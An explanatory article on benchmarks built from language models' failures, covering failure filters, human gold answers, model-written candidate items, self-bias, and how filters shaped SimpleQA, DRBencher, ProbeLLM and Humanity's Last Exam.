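# Benchmarks Built from a Model's Own Failures: Hard Items, Human Gold Answers and the Meaning of a Low Pass Rate

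## What a benchmark built from model failures is

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers that researchers use to compare models' scores. Since 2018, researchers have built many hard benchmarks for language models in the same way. They gather more questions than they need, run a strong model on them, keep the ones it gets wrong, and have people supply or confirm the correct answers. Scores on these benchmarks usually start low, partly because of how the questions were chosen.

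Suppose a team wants to test everyday reasoning about dates. It has a language model write 1,000 questions, each with a proposed answer. One question is: "A public library in Leeds lends books for exactly three weeks. If the due date falls on a Sunday or a public holiday, it moves to the next day that is neither. A reader borrows a book on Wednesday 4 December 2024. When is it due?" The proposed answer is 27 December. The team then puts all 1,000 questions to a second model. For the library question, this model counts forward 21 days to Christmas Day, adds one day and answers 26 December. That is wrong because 26 December is Boxing Day, which is also a public holiday in England.

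The two answers differ, so the question stays. The team throws out the 900 questions on which the second model agreed with the proposed answer. Next, two people work through the remaining 100 without seeing what either model wrote. Both give 27 December for the library question, and it enters the test with that answer attached. On 20 other questions the two people disagree with each other or side with the second model, and the team drops those. The finished test has 80 questions. (A current frontier model would very probably remember Boxing Day. A question that really stumped one would be much harder to check on the page.)

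An *item* is a question or task together with its correct answer. The *gold answer* is the answer that counts as correct when researchers grade a model; here it is 27 December. The 1,000 drafts form the *candidate pool*, and the model that wrote them is the *generator model*. The *reference model* is the one whose mistakes determined which items were kept. The same model can be both generator and reference, and some builders use a panel of several reference models. The *failure filter* is the rule that keeps an item only if the reference model, or the panel, gets it wrong. In the example it kept 100 of the 1,000 items, a *kept share* of 10%.

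A model's *pass rate* is the share of items on which its answer matches the gold answer. A matching answer is correct only if the gold answer is right. A *held-out model* is one that took no part in generating or filtering the items. An *adversarial benchmark* is any benchmark whose items people chose or wrote because some model fails them.

### Why builders select on failure

Models kept scoring so high on ordinary benchmarks that the benchmarks could no longer measure progress. GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, appeared in 2018, and its creators thought the methods of the day could not solve it. Models saturated it within a year, according to Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) in *Dynabench*. The organisers of its successor, SuperGLUE, asked other researchers to submit tasks but had to reject most of them, because BERT, a language model that Google had released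 in 2018, already matched or beat a majority vote of crowdworkers on them. Bowman and Dahl (2021) describe this in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* and add that models had since effectively saturated the eight remaining tasks too. SuperGLUE was in a sense already built from model failures, though its organisers filtered whole tasks instead of single items.

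The same thing happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, give scores above 90% on MMLU as the reason for building Humanity's Last Exam. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score. They may have left it out for reasons other than saturation. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that ranks models on an index of benchmarks, removed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from that index because it considered it saturated.

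A high score is not in itself the trouble. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation as the loss of reliable power to tell the top models apart, and they estimate it from leaderboards. They take the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and compare the gap with the noise that one would expect from a test of finite size:

SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ]

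R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

Here m is the effective number of items. They set it to the square root of the actual number so that a few very large test sets do not dominate the comparison. For a test of 10,000 items, m is 100. If the best model scores 93% and the fifth 91%, the standard error is 3.8 points, R is 0.52 and the index is 0.76, which is in their "high" band. If the fifth model instead scores 83%, the index drops below 0.01.

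Of the 60 benchmarks Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. That count depends heavily on the square root. With the real 10,000 items in the formula, the standard error in the first case would be 0.38 points, and a two-point gap would look decisive. When they used the real item counts, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same band. So the evidence that some benchmarks are more saturated than others is much stronger than the evidence that about half are saturated.

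The index also depends on the gaps between models' scores, not on how high the scores are. Five models scoring around 5% would be as hard to tell apart as five scoring around 95%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation when the scores are far below the ceiling. A failure filter reliably lowers scores, but it may not produce the spread between models that the builders were missing.

When hard items work, a test needs fewer of them to detect the same proportional reduction in errors. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand items are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%. Detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1%, which removes the same proportion of the remaining errors, takes roughly a hundred times as many. Careful human answers cost money, so a builder would much rather pay for the smaller, harder test.

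Bowman and Dahl, however, oppose building a test from items that a reference model fails. This selection removes whatever the reference model already does well, so the test can lose whole skills that the task requires. A new model can also rank higher by making different mistakes from the reference model's rather than fewer, because the items that would expose its own mistakes were left out of the test. Kiela and colleagues defend the method by arguing that worst-case performance matters more than average performance for systems in critical use. This is a good argument for a stress test, but a weaker one for a percentage that readers take as a measure of ability.

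### Three designs that share a name

Researchers do not agree on what to call these methods. Bowman and Dahl use "adversarial filtering" for every pipeline that keeps the examples a model fails. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reserves the term for removing examples from an existing dataset, and treats having people write examples to make a model fail as a separate method. Since then, it has also become common to have a model write the questions. The designs differ most in the pool of candidate items they leave behind, which determines what researchers can later learn about the filter's effect.

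Filtering an existing dataset doesn't require writing new items. Phang and colleagues took four published datasets and applied an algorithm, AFLite, to their validation sets. AFLite starts with the reference model's numerical representation of each item. It trains many weak classifiers on random portions of the training data, has them predict the labels of the test items, and removes every test item that a large enough share of them gets right. It repeats this process until there is little left to remove. For most reference models, the first round removed more than half of the items. Because the full set is kept, anyone can compare a model's scores before and after filtering.

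The pool is harder to define when people test questions on a model as they write them. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. They gave each crowdworker a passage and one of those three labels, and asked for a statement that fitted the label but that the model would misjudge. The worker saw the model's prediction at once and could try again, up to five times in the first round of collection and ten in later ones. Other people then checked the statements that the model had misjudged.

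A writer who has seen the model fail on an idiom will naturally try another idiom. From the second attempt onwards, the drafts depend on the reference model, so the benchmark is not a filtered version of an independent set of questions. Nie and colleagues kept the attempts that the model got right as training data, but those were written to fool one model and are not a neutral sample of the task.

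Benchmarks built this way can still produce high scores. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote elementary questions, ran each one four times on each of five panel models, and kept it if at least one of the twenty runs produced an error. They built a family of four related prompts around each question they used. The five best models still pass 96% to 98% of the finished benchmark on a single attempt. How low the scores go depends partly on how strict the failure filter is, which the label "adversarial" does not specify.

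In the remaining design, a model generates the questions itself, as in the library example. In *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026), a program picks an entity such as a mountain from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and computes a quantity from its stored properties, for instance the air pressure at the summit. A language model then writes a question that describes the mountain without naming it. The same model also serves as the reference model. It tries to answer the question, first from memory and then with a browser and other tools, and the program discards questions the model solves too often. The gold answers come from executed code. People only judge at the end whether each question and answer are valid, and they accepted 76% of the pairs. The strongest frontier model in the evaluation scored 20%.

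*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) has no gold answers. A model extracts unsolved research questions from biomedical sources, and three reference models attempt each one. The hardest subset consists of the questions that all three fail, which came to 49% of the 525 questions in the most cleanly labelled part of the collection. Because nobody knows the answers, a judge model grades each response against a checklist that another model drafted in advance. A question counts as "solved" when a response meets enough of the checklist, which does not establish that the answer is correct.

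Using a model to write questions makes it easy to build a large pool, and the builders can record every draft, including the discarded ones. However, the pool contains only the kinds of questions the model tends to generate.

### The line of descent

The history begins with *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018), which asked models to pick the right continuation of a video caption from four endings. A language model wrote 1,023 candidate wrong endings for each caption, a group of small classifiers selected the ones that were hard to tell from the real ending, and crowdworkers checked the result. This filtered the wrong endings rather than whole items. People scored 88% and the best models scored under 60%, but BERT soon passed 86%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found that BERT still scored about 75% when they hid the caption, so the machine-written endings must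 have contained clues that they were wrong. They rebuilt the dataset with a better generator and with BERT as the filter, and every model scored below 48%, while people scored above 95%.

Later in 2019, *Adversarial NLI* replaced the generator with human writers, and in 2021 *Dynabench* made this method available on an open web platform. Later benchmarks applied the approach to general-purpose chat models. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions written to elicit wrong answers from OpenAI's own models. Humanity's Last Exam used a similar method, with academic experts writing the questions. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on that exam, and the later GPT-5 scored 25.3%. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page listed Humanity's Last Exam among its legacy evaluations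 and included a version named HLE-Diamond in its current index.

### What a pass rate of 10% could mean

Suppose a model passes 8 of the 80 items in the invented date test. It may be bad at reasoning about dates, in which case it would also have failed most of the original 1,000 questions.

A model that scores low on such a benchmark could be the reference model itself, or a close relative. The reference model agreed with the proposed answer on 900 of the 1,000 drafts, and the test is drawn entirely from the other 100. Bowman and Dahl point out that one could build a benchmark for any model that ever errs using only its errors. *Adversarial NLI* comes close to a real case. The BERT model used as the reference in the first round scores 0% on that round's test set, "by design" as Nie and colleagues put it, but 91.3% on SNLI, an older, unfiltered test of the same task.

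The answer key could also be at fault. If the generator model had left out the words "in Leeds", 26 December would be a correct answer for a library in New York, but the test would still mark it wrong. This is a practical worry because Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) rebuilt SimpleQA as *SimpleQA Verified* partly to fix incorrect labels, and the expert audits in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found flaws in all six physics benchmarks they covered.

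Any mixture of these causes can produce the same 10%, so a reader can't tell them apart from the pass rate alone. Scoring the same model on the unfiltered pool would show the filter's effect, and scoring held-out models would show whether the items are hard in general or only for the model used to select them. Neither would reveal wrong gold answers, since any model that answers those items correctly is marked wrong. To find those errors, someone has to answer the items again.

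## Using a frontier model to write candidate items

Many benchmark builders now have a frontier model draft the items because it is fast and cheap. Wrong gold answers and questions with two right answers usually enter a benchmark during drafting. Drafting also determines which topics the benchmark can cover, since a failure filter only removes items.

### From seed material to a candidate pool

Generation starts from seed material, such as a list of topics, a document, a database record or existing questions. For the invented date test, the seeds could be a table of public holidays by country and a list of situations in which people count days, such as library loans, visas and notice periods. A program picks a combination of seeds and inserts it into a prompt that also specifies the question format and the kind of answer allowed. The model returns a draft item with a provisional answer, which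 serves as the gold answer until someone confirms it.

A model that receives similar prompts a thousand times will write many versions of the same few questions, so the builders remove near-duplicates. They then check that each remaining question is valid, meaning that it has exactly one answer and that the answer follows from the information given. Programs and other models can do part of this checking, and people do the rest.

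Automatic checks can remove many of the questions a model drafts. In *Generate-Then-Validate* (2025), small language models wrote 8,200 multiple-choice questions for a school course in environmental science, 200 for each of 41 learning objectives. A format check left 6,043 questions. A check on the model's confidence in the answer, with a 90% threshold, left 3,426, and a check that each question matched its objective left 3,205.

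The confidence check is poorly suited to a hard benchmark. If a model assigns 90% confidence to an answer, the question is probably clear, but the failure filter will probably remove it as too easy. Low-confidence questions include both hard ones and badly written ones, and the confidence score doesn't separate them. Hard items therefore need checks that take more work.

### How a model can write a question it cannot answer

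A model asked only for a question and its answer tends to write questions it can answer. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had three models write test texts for translation from languages with little training data. The texts were easier to translate when the model also wrote a reference translation. For Gemini 2.5 Pro writing in Bemba, a language of Zambia, an automatic error score fell from 8.49 to 2.73. For Claude Opus 4, it fell only from 4.07 to 3.89. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models avoid texts they cannot translate well.

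To get harder questions, the builder has to give the generator an advantage over the solver. One option is to have the generator start from the answer. Multiplying two large primes is quick, but recovering them from the product can be practically impossible. Similarly, it is easy to collect a few odd facts about a known mountain, but much harder to identify the mountain from those facts.

Another advantage is access to a document or a tool. A generator that has just read page 140 of an annual report can ask about a footnote there, while the solver has to find the page. A generator with a Python interpreter can ask for the result of a chain of twenty simple operations on binary numbers. If a solver without Python gets each step right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all twenty right about 36% of the time.

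The generator also doesn't need an advantage on any single question if it can try many and see which ones the solver fails. *Ask-E* (2026) describes training set-ups that use this idea, with one model as both generator and solver. The model earns a reward as generator for questions at the edge of the solver's ability, and as solver for correct answers.

Models may also be better at checking answers than at finding them. *UQ* (2025) had models answer 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and then judge one another's answers without the key. As models got stronger, their accuracy in judging rose faster than their accuracy in answering. A generator could therefore catch some bad drafts on subjects where it cannot reliably answer the questions itself.

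Writing a valid hard question still takes skill. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to write one question, with its answer, in each of 44 areas of mathematics. Other models could object that a question was ill-posed or its answer wrong. Judge models ruled on the objections, and people decided the cases where the judges disagreed. An item was acceptable if it survived the objections, which is a weaker standard than a verified answer. With up to five attempts per area, GPT-3.5 produced an acceptable item in only 8 areas, while the four frontier models, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, did so in all 44. The experiment shows that frontier models can write sound questions. Because each model also had to answer its own question, it doesn't show that they can write sound questions they are unable to answer.

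### DRBencher: computing the answer first

Lee and colleagues compute each DRBencher answer before any question exists. In their Mount Fuji example, the program applies a formula for air pressure to the mountain's elevation:

P = P₀ · exp(−Mgh / RT)

Here P₀ is the pressure at sea level, M the molar mass of air, g the acceleration due to gravity, h the elevation, R the gas constant and T the temperature in kelvin. At an elevation of 3,776 metres and a temperature of 15 °C, the pressure is 64.8 kilopascals. A question like this has to state the temperature, because at 0 °C the formula gives 63.2 kilopascals, about 2.4% lower, and most DRBencher answers must fall within 2% of the gold answer.

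The program then collects chains of linked facts that lead one or two steps away from Mount Fuji in Wikidata. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, turns each chain into a clue, favoring unusual facts over generic ones. Each clue must agree with both the chain and the relevant Wikipedia article, and an item needs at least three clues from separate chains. The model writes the question from these clues in a second call. The pipeline recomputes the answer and discards any question that is ambiguous or contains the mountain's name or the answer.

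In the failure filter, the same model attempts each surviving question ten times from memory and ten times with tools. The question stays only if fewer than half of the attempts succeed in each round. To remove near-duplicates, the program converts every question into a vector of length 1, so that questions with similar meanings get similar vectors. The distance between two questions is 1 minus the dot product of their vectors, and any pair closer than 0.3 counts as near-duplicates. The program repeatedly deletes the question with the most near-duplicates until no such pairs remain.

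This produced 354 questions. Seven experienced annotators reviewed them, the first author made the final decisions, and 268 passed. Of the 86 rejected items, 30 rested on outdated or incorrect data, and 22 of those were in finance, where company figures change every quarter. Another 24 had descriptions that were ambiguous or could fit more than one thing. In 19, the language model introduced a false statement. For instance, Wikidata may record that a compound was found in an organism, and the model would write that the organism produces it. Nine items identified an entity wrongly, and the last four took a fact about an intermediate entity in a chain and applied it to the question's target.

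Executing code therefore guarantees that the arithmetic is correct, but the question can still describe the wrong mountain or fail to identify a particular one.

Claude Opus 4.6, which had the top score of 20%, identified the hidden entity 86% of the time. In most of its failures, it had the right entity but gave the wrong figure because it used an approximate number from memory. Lee and colleagues list no browser in the evaluation settings, so the models apparently had to remember figures that the program had read from a database. If so, the 20% mostly measures recall of exact figures, though DRBencher is meant for agents that can look things up. The questions are not trivial even with tools, since gpt-oss-120b had tools in the second round of filtering and still failed each surviving question more than half the time.

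Longer chains made the questions harder. Lee and colleagues measure chain length by adding the number of entities a solver must identify to the number of properties it must look up. Average accuracy across six models fell from 18.8% when this sum was two to 7.4% when it was four or more. But among questions with a sum of two, the average was 37.5% in history and 6.0% in finance. The obscurity of the figure seems to matter at least as much as the number of steps needed to find it.

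Because gpt-oss-120b both wrote and filtered the questions, Lee and colleagues repeated the filtering with Llama 4 Maverick on the same questions. gpt-oss-120b kept 113 questions and Llama kept 193, with 89 in common. They conclude that the choice of filter model sets the level of difficulty without affecting which answers are valid, and note that the gold answers matched on all 89 shared questions. Those answers could hardly have differed, since a program had computed them before either model filtered anything. The overlap is more informative, because Llama, which they describe as the weaker filter, removed 24 of the 113 questions that gpt-oss-120b had failed. Some of that is chance, given ten attempts per round, but the choice of filter model probably affects which questions survive as well as how many.

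### ProbeLLM: searching near past failures

DRBencher finds hard questions by making many and testing them afterwards. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses each failure to decide what to ask next. It starts with questions that the target model gets wrong, taken from five existing benchmarks. A generator (GPT-5.2 in the main experiment) then writes new questions from these, either by looking for a topic unlike those already covered (broad search) or by varying an existing question, for example by changing a name or a quantity (local search). The generator can use web search and Python to write the question and establish the reference answer. The target model then answers, and a judge model compares its answer with the reference answer.

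The questions form a tree, with each new question attached to the one that prompted it. To choose where to continue, the system gives each question v, with parent u, a score:

score(v) = E(v)/N(v) + β √( ln N(u) / N(v) )

N(v) is the number of new questions the system has generated from v, and E(v) is how many of those the target model failed. The first term raises the score of questions that often lead to failures, and the second raises the score of questions the search has hardly tried. The constant β sets the balance between them. Suppose β is 0.5 and the parent has 12 visits. A question with 6 failures in 10 tries scores 0.85, while one with 1 failure in 2 tries scores 1.06, so the search picks the second question, which it has explored less.

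Huang and colleagues ran 100 of these steps per benchmark for each of 12 target models. When the search started from MMLU, error rates on the new questions ranged from 36% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and gpt-oss-20b to 86% for Llama 3.1 8B. An earlier method, AutoDetect, which groups failures by topic and then writes harder questions on each topic, produced a 67% error rate on the same Llama model with the same generator. Questions cost less than ten cents each on average. These percentages don't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, because the search is designed to focus on areas where the model has already failed.

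Four doctoral students and an undergraduate in computer science rated a sample of the items. On average they judged 93.6% answerable, 96.4% unambiguous and 93.6% correctly answered. These are good figures, but the raters saw the reference answer and its supporting evidence alongside the question. Accepting a plausible answer is much easier than finding out independently that it is wrong, particularly on subjects as specialised as electron spectroscopy. One of the published failures asks for a database design for a public library, a task with many acceptable answers, although the system is supposed to keep to questions with well-defined answers.

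The results with other generators give another reason for caution. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions, GPT-5.2 failed 32% of them and the much smaller Ministral 8B failed 55%. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote them, the figures were 46% and 61%. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the method works with different generators. The results would also fit a simpler explanation, that Llama wrote more wrong reference answers. Wrong reference answers raise a strong model's failure rate more than a weak one's, because the strong model would otherwise have got more of those items right, and the gap between the two models narrowed from 23 points to 15. Human ratings of each generator's questions would help settle this.

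### XL-DocBench: models propose, experts decide

*XL-DocBench* (2026) uses much more human work per item. Its questions are about professional documents, such as annual reports, regulations and clinical guidelines, with a median length of 211 pages. A program organises each document as a tree, with chapter and section summaries above the individual pages. A model reads the summaries of several branches and proposes a question that should require information from all of them. Quotas for twelve kinds of reasoning ensure that the benchmark includes rarer kinds, such as counterfactual questions.

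The pipeline then drops any question that a judge model finds can still be answered with one of the branches missing. For the remaining questions, a model adds detail from lower levels of the tree and drafts a provisional answer. Another check gives a judge the question without any document and rejects it if the judge can answer from general knowledge or the wording. This check rejected more candidates than any other filter.

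Finally, 194 human experts used the full documents to answer the questions again, marked the pages and quotations that supported each answer, and repaired or removed faulty items. Of 3,550 candidates, 2,104 (59%) passed. The builders then removed 585 of these as too easy, which left 1,519, or 43% of the original candidates. The best system they tested, GPT-5.4 with a method for retrieving relevant pages, answered 44% correctly.

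The experts found that the questions relied on far fewer pages than the models had listed. For questions in the final set, the models listed an average of 9.1 supporting pages, while the experts marked 2.3. The missing-branch check was meant to ensure that every question drew on several parts of a document, but 416 of the final questions (27%) rely on a single page.

The three generators' yields are not comparable. XL-DocBench's 59% is the share that passed expert review before the final cut for difficulty. DRBencher's 76% applies only to questions that had already survived a failure filter, and ProbeLLM's ratings come from a sample.

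### Narrow variety and missing topics

Experts can repair a bad candidate, but reviewing candidates won't reveal topics that the generator left out. Asking for variety in the prompt gives only limited help. Xu and colleagues prompted three models to write texts in Bemba and Aymara on different topics and in different lengths and styles. Each model's texts still resembled one another more closely than they resembled other models' texts, even when their topics were unrelated. All three models used a less varied vocabulary than human writers, and the researchers classed 22% of Gemini's texts as degenerate because they were so repetitive. The models have a limited command of both languages, and Xu and colleagues expect far weaker patterns in languages with plenty of training data.

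Measures of variety can also disagree. Lee and colleagues compared DRBencher with three human-made benchmarks and found that it had the widest spread of meanings but also the most repeated wording. Its score for overlap in wording was 0.384, and the next highest was 0.248. The wider spread of meanings is partly to be expected, because DRBencher covers five subject areas and one of the comparison sets, MATH-500, contains only mathematics.

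Removing near-duplicates doesn't add anything that was missing from the pool. DRBencher can only generate questions whose answers a formula can compute from stored values, which rules out argument, causal explanation and open-ended synthesis, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. It can also draw only on categories named in its topic list. *XL-DocBench* sets quotas for twelve kinds of reasoning, but quotas can only cover kinds that someone has thought of in advance. The paper also lists a possible style bias from the model-written drafts among its limitations.

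### Do models score higher on their own questions?

A model may have an advantage on a benchmark it wrote, called self-bias, if it writes about what it knows in wording that suits it. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models each write a benchmark, then tested every model on all seven. Since some benchmarks were harder than others, they divided each model's accuracy by the group's average on the same benchmark. Self-bias is this ratio on the model's own benchmark minus its ratio on a human-made one. If a model scores 66% on its own benchmark and 60% on the human-made one, and the group averages 60% on both, its self-bias is 1.10 − 1.00 = 0.10.

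The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the group average were 60%, those biases would give a model an advantage of about 6 and 3.5 points, respectively. Some models showed a negative bias on generated benchmarks in general. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to contamination, since those models had probably seen the human-made tests in training, which inflated the scores used for comparison.

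They then tried to separate the causes. They had each model paraphrase the human-made questions to isolate the effect of wording. To isolate subject matter, they had another model, o3-mini, reword each generator's questions and answer them in place of human annotators. They isolated the answer key by keeping the human questions but using the generator's own answers. In mathematics the effects were 0.021 for wording, 0.025 for subject matter and 0.092 for the answer key. In language understanding they were 0.006, 0.008 and 0.055. The parts add up to more than the total, so the split is approximate, but the answer key clearly has the largest effect. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key often makes it again when taking the test, and then gets credit for it.

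Xu and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in translation. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts per language pair, and ranked the three models' translations from first to third. When an independent program scored the translations, a model's average rank was 0.09 to 0.24 places better on its own texts than on the other models' texts. When the model that wrote the texts also judged the translations, the advantage grew to 0.26 to 0.55 places, and each model ranked itself first.

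Human gold answers should therefore remove most self-bias. Going by the estimates from Yuan and colleagues, subject matter and wording would each still contribute one or two points in mathematics. However, a failure filter can discard faulty items before a human sees them. Suppose the generator is also the reference model, and it fails to account for Boxing Day when it writes the provisional answer to the library question. If it makes the same mistake when it attempts the question, the two answers agree, and the filter discards the item as solved. The pipeline is then most likely to miss the mistakes the model makes most consistently, unless a program, another model or a person supplies the provisional answer.

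Mixing generators helps with this. In Yuan and colleagues' method, each model draws on topic lists from all the generators, the models paraphrase one another's questions, and each reconsiders its answers after seeing the others'. The final benchmark takes more items from generators whose results agree with those of the combined set. On average, the correlation between models' scores on the generated benchmark and on human-made ones rose from 0.655 to 0.833, and self-bias fell to nearly zero. The weighting assumes that agreement indicates quality, so it would not remove a mistake that all the models share.

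Human seed questions, such as those ProbeLLM takes from the five benchmarks, start the search from topics that people thought worth asking about. They can also keep the generator's habits out of the test material entirely. When Xu and colleagues used human-written texts, the only remaining self-bias came from the models' judging. But published seeds may already be in the training data, and a lightly varied copy of a familiar question could be easier than it looks.

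## Filtering for the items a model fails

Once the candidate pool exists, the builder runs the reference models on it and throws away what they can answer. The procedure has the same outline in almost every benchmark:

1. Choose the reference models, the number of attempts each one gets, and whether it may use tools such as web search. Call the total number of attempts per item N.
2. Put the item to the models and collect the N answers.
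3. Have a grader, who may be a person or a model, compare each answer with the provisional gold answer.
4. Keep the item if at least t of the N answers are wrong.
5. Otherwise discard the item, or return it to the writer, who may change it and go back to step 2.

The threshold t makes the largest difference. One wrong answer is enough to keep an item when t is 1, while every attempt must fail when t equals N. If a model gets an item right half the time, then over four independent attempts the item has a 15 in 16 chance of being kept when t is 1 and a 1 in 16 chance when t is 4. DRBencher falls in between, keeping a question when at least six of ten attempts fail.

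### SimpleQA: one wrong answer is enough

Wei and colleagues had OpenAI's annotators write the SimpleQA questions, such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" Each annotator supplied an answer and a link to a supporting web page, then marked four responses from OpenAI models as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A question could go forward only if at least one response was incorrect. Otherwise, the annotator had to write a new one. A second annotator later independently answered every question that passed.

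The filter keeps a question if even one of the four models answers with a false name. It rejects a question that all four decline to answer, because a refusal doesn't count as a failure. The filter therefore favours questions that models tend to answer with a guess, which suits a benchmark meant to test whether models recognise which questions they can answer correctly.

When t is 1, the weakest model on the panel has the most influence on which questions are kept. For most of the collection period, the four responses came from GPT-4 models with different release dates. Towards the end, Wei and colleagues replaced one of these with GPT-3.5 to make the questions slightly easier, so that scores would also differ among smaller models. This made the questions easier because one failure was enough to keep a question, and GPT-3.5 fails many that GPT-4 can answer. In the finished benchmark, GPT-4o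 answered 38.2% of the 4,326 questions correctly and o1-preview 42.7%.

*HeurekaBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that assist with scientific research, has a similarly lenient filter. The builders discard a multiple-choice question only if GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both answer it correctly. For open-ended questions, a model grades each answer from 1 to 5, and the builders discard the question only if both answers score above 3. The filter is meant to reduce the risk that a model can answer from what it learned in training, but it is rather loose for that, since a question GPT-4o has memorized will stay if Claude gets it wrong.

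### Humanity's Last Exam: every model has to fail

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used a stricter filter for *Humanity's Last Exam*. Contributors entered a question and an answer on a website, which sent the question to several frontier models. Questions with an image went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. GPT-4o then judged whether each response matched the contributor's answer. A short-answer question could go to human reviewers only if every model answered it incorrectly.

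Under this rule the strongest model has the most influence, and adding weak models changes little. A mathematician who blogs as cesaregardito writes in *Humanity's last exam* that the website tried three "basic" models first and ran two "advanced" ones only if all three failed. This order saves money without changing which questions pass the filter. He counts five models, while Phan and colleagues list six for text questions, so the panel may have changed during collection. The basic models failed most of his harder questions, but o1 then solved them on the first try.

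GPT-4o and o1 had both been on the panel, but in the final evaluation they still answered some questions correctly (8.0% in o1's case). Phan and colleagues left these questions in the exam rather than filter again, because they preferred not to filter so aggressively. They did check for questions that a model could answer with web search but not without it, and human reviewers removed the ones that were easy to look up. Frontier models' scores were about the same afterwards.

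### Guessing on multiple choice

About a quarter of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam are multiple-choice, with five or more options. A filter that keeps only the questions every model fails works badly on these because a model can guess correctly. Suppose six models know nothing about a five-option question and each picks at random. The chance that all six are wrong is 0.8⁶, or 26%, so the filter would discard about three quarters of such questions. If it allowed one correct answer, it would keep 66% of them, or 89% if the questions had ten options.

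Phan and colleagues give two versions of their rule for multiple-choice questions. In the appendix, at most one model may answer correctly, while in the main text, the models must do worse on average than random guessing. The two versions agree for a text-only question with five options, since one correct answer from six models is 17% and guessing would give 20%. A question with an image is tested on only four models, so one correct answer is 25%. With five options, the appendix's rule would keep that question and the main text's rule would reject it. The later journal version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, also contains both rules and reports that models score higher on the multiple-choice questions than on the others.

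Real models also don't guess evenly. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested models on legal multiple-choice items with the question hidden, showing only the options. Llama 3.1 8B picked option A on 92% of the items. A was correct on 29% of the items, and the model scored 29.2%, higher than the score of DeepSeek R1, a far stronger model. If a builder puts the correct answer last, a model that defaults to A will fail the item even if the question is easy. Shuffling the options between attempts would help.

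### What writers do to get a question through

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper to anyone with an accepted question. Contributors could earn nothing from a question if even one model solved it, or if two did on multiple choice. Contributors' own accounts show that these incentives affected what they wrote.

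cesaregardito began with group theory at the level of a good undergraduate, and the models solved it. He moved on to material from his master's degree, with the same result. Then he tried modular representation theory, the narrow field of his doctorate, and some questions finally got through. He points out that these questions weren't necessarily harder than the master's-level ones, only about less common topics. He had expected Galois theory, a standard part of advanced algebra, to cause trouble because similar questions can have very different answers, but not one of his Galois theory questions survived. His explanation is that the models had seen plenty of Galois theory in training and very little about his own specialism.

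This is one person's experience, and he kept no systematic record, but it suggests that a strict filter can select for obscurity as much as difficulty. A model may fail his accepted questions because it is weak at mathematics, or because its training data did not include the few theorems they rest on.

When a model reached the right answer by reasoning that made no sense, he also tried writing a related question where the same guess would be wrong. This worked once, and that question is one of his two in the final exam. In the official guidelines, Phan and colleagues similarly advised question writers to change a question's parameters, for instance by adding answer options, if a model was right for the wrong reasons.

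This is reasonable advice, since a lucky guess isn't evidence of knowledge. But each revision also gives the models a new chance to fail. If all the models fail a question together 10% of the time, and a writer submits ten versions that differ only in wording, there is a 65% chance that at least one version will pass the filter, assuming independent results. Even a writer acting in good faith will think the last change made the question hard.

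An economist describes a different difficulty in *Writing Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day. Often several models got his question wrong but at least one got it right, which was enough to block it. His son suggested asking for hyperfactorials. The hyperfactorial of 4, for example, is 1¹ × 2² × 3³ × 4⁴, or 27,648. They found some fairly small numbers for which every model gave a wrong result, but the human reviewers rejected the question as too simple. The exam excluded straightforward calculations, simple trick questions and anything that ordinary people could easily answer, even when all the models failed.

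The reviewers therefore removed questions that most people could answer, in addition to those the failure filter had removed because models could answer them. The remaining questions are difficult for both, which is appropriate for an expert exam. But the exam can't reveal the odd gaps that the Economist Writing Every Day post describes, where a model outperforms specialists on one question and does worse than a schoolchild on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* was built with elementary questions to find those gaps.

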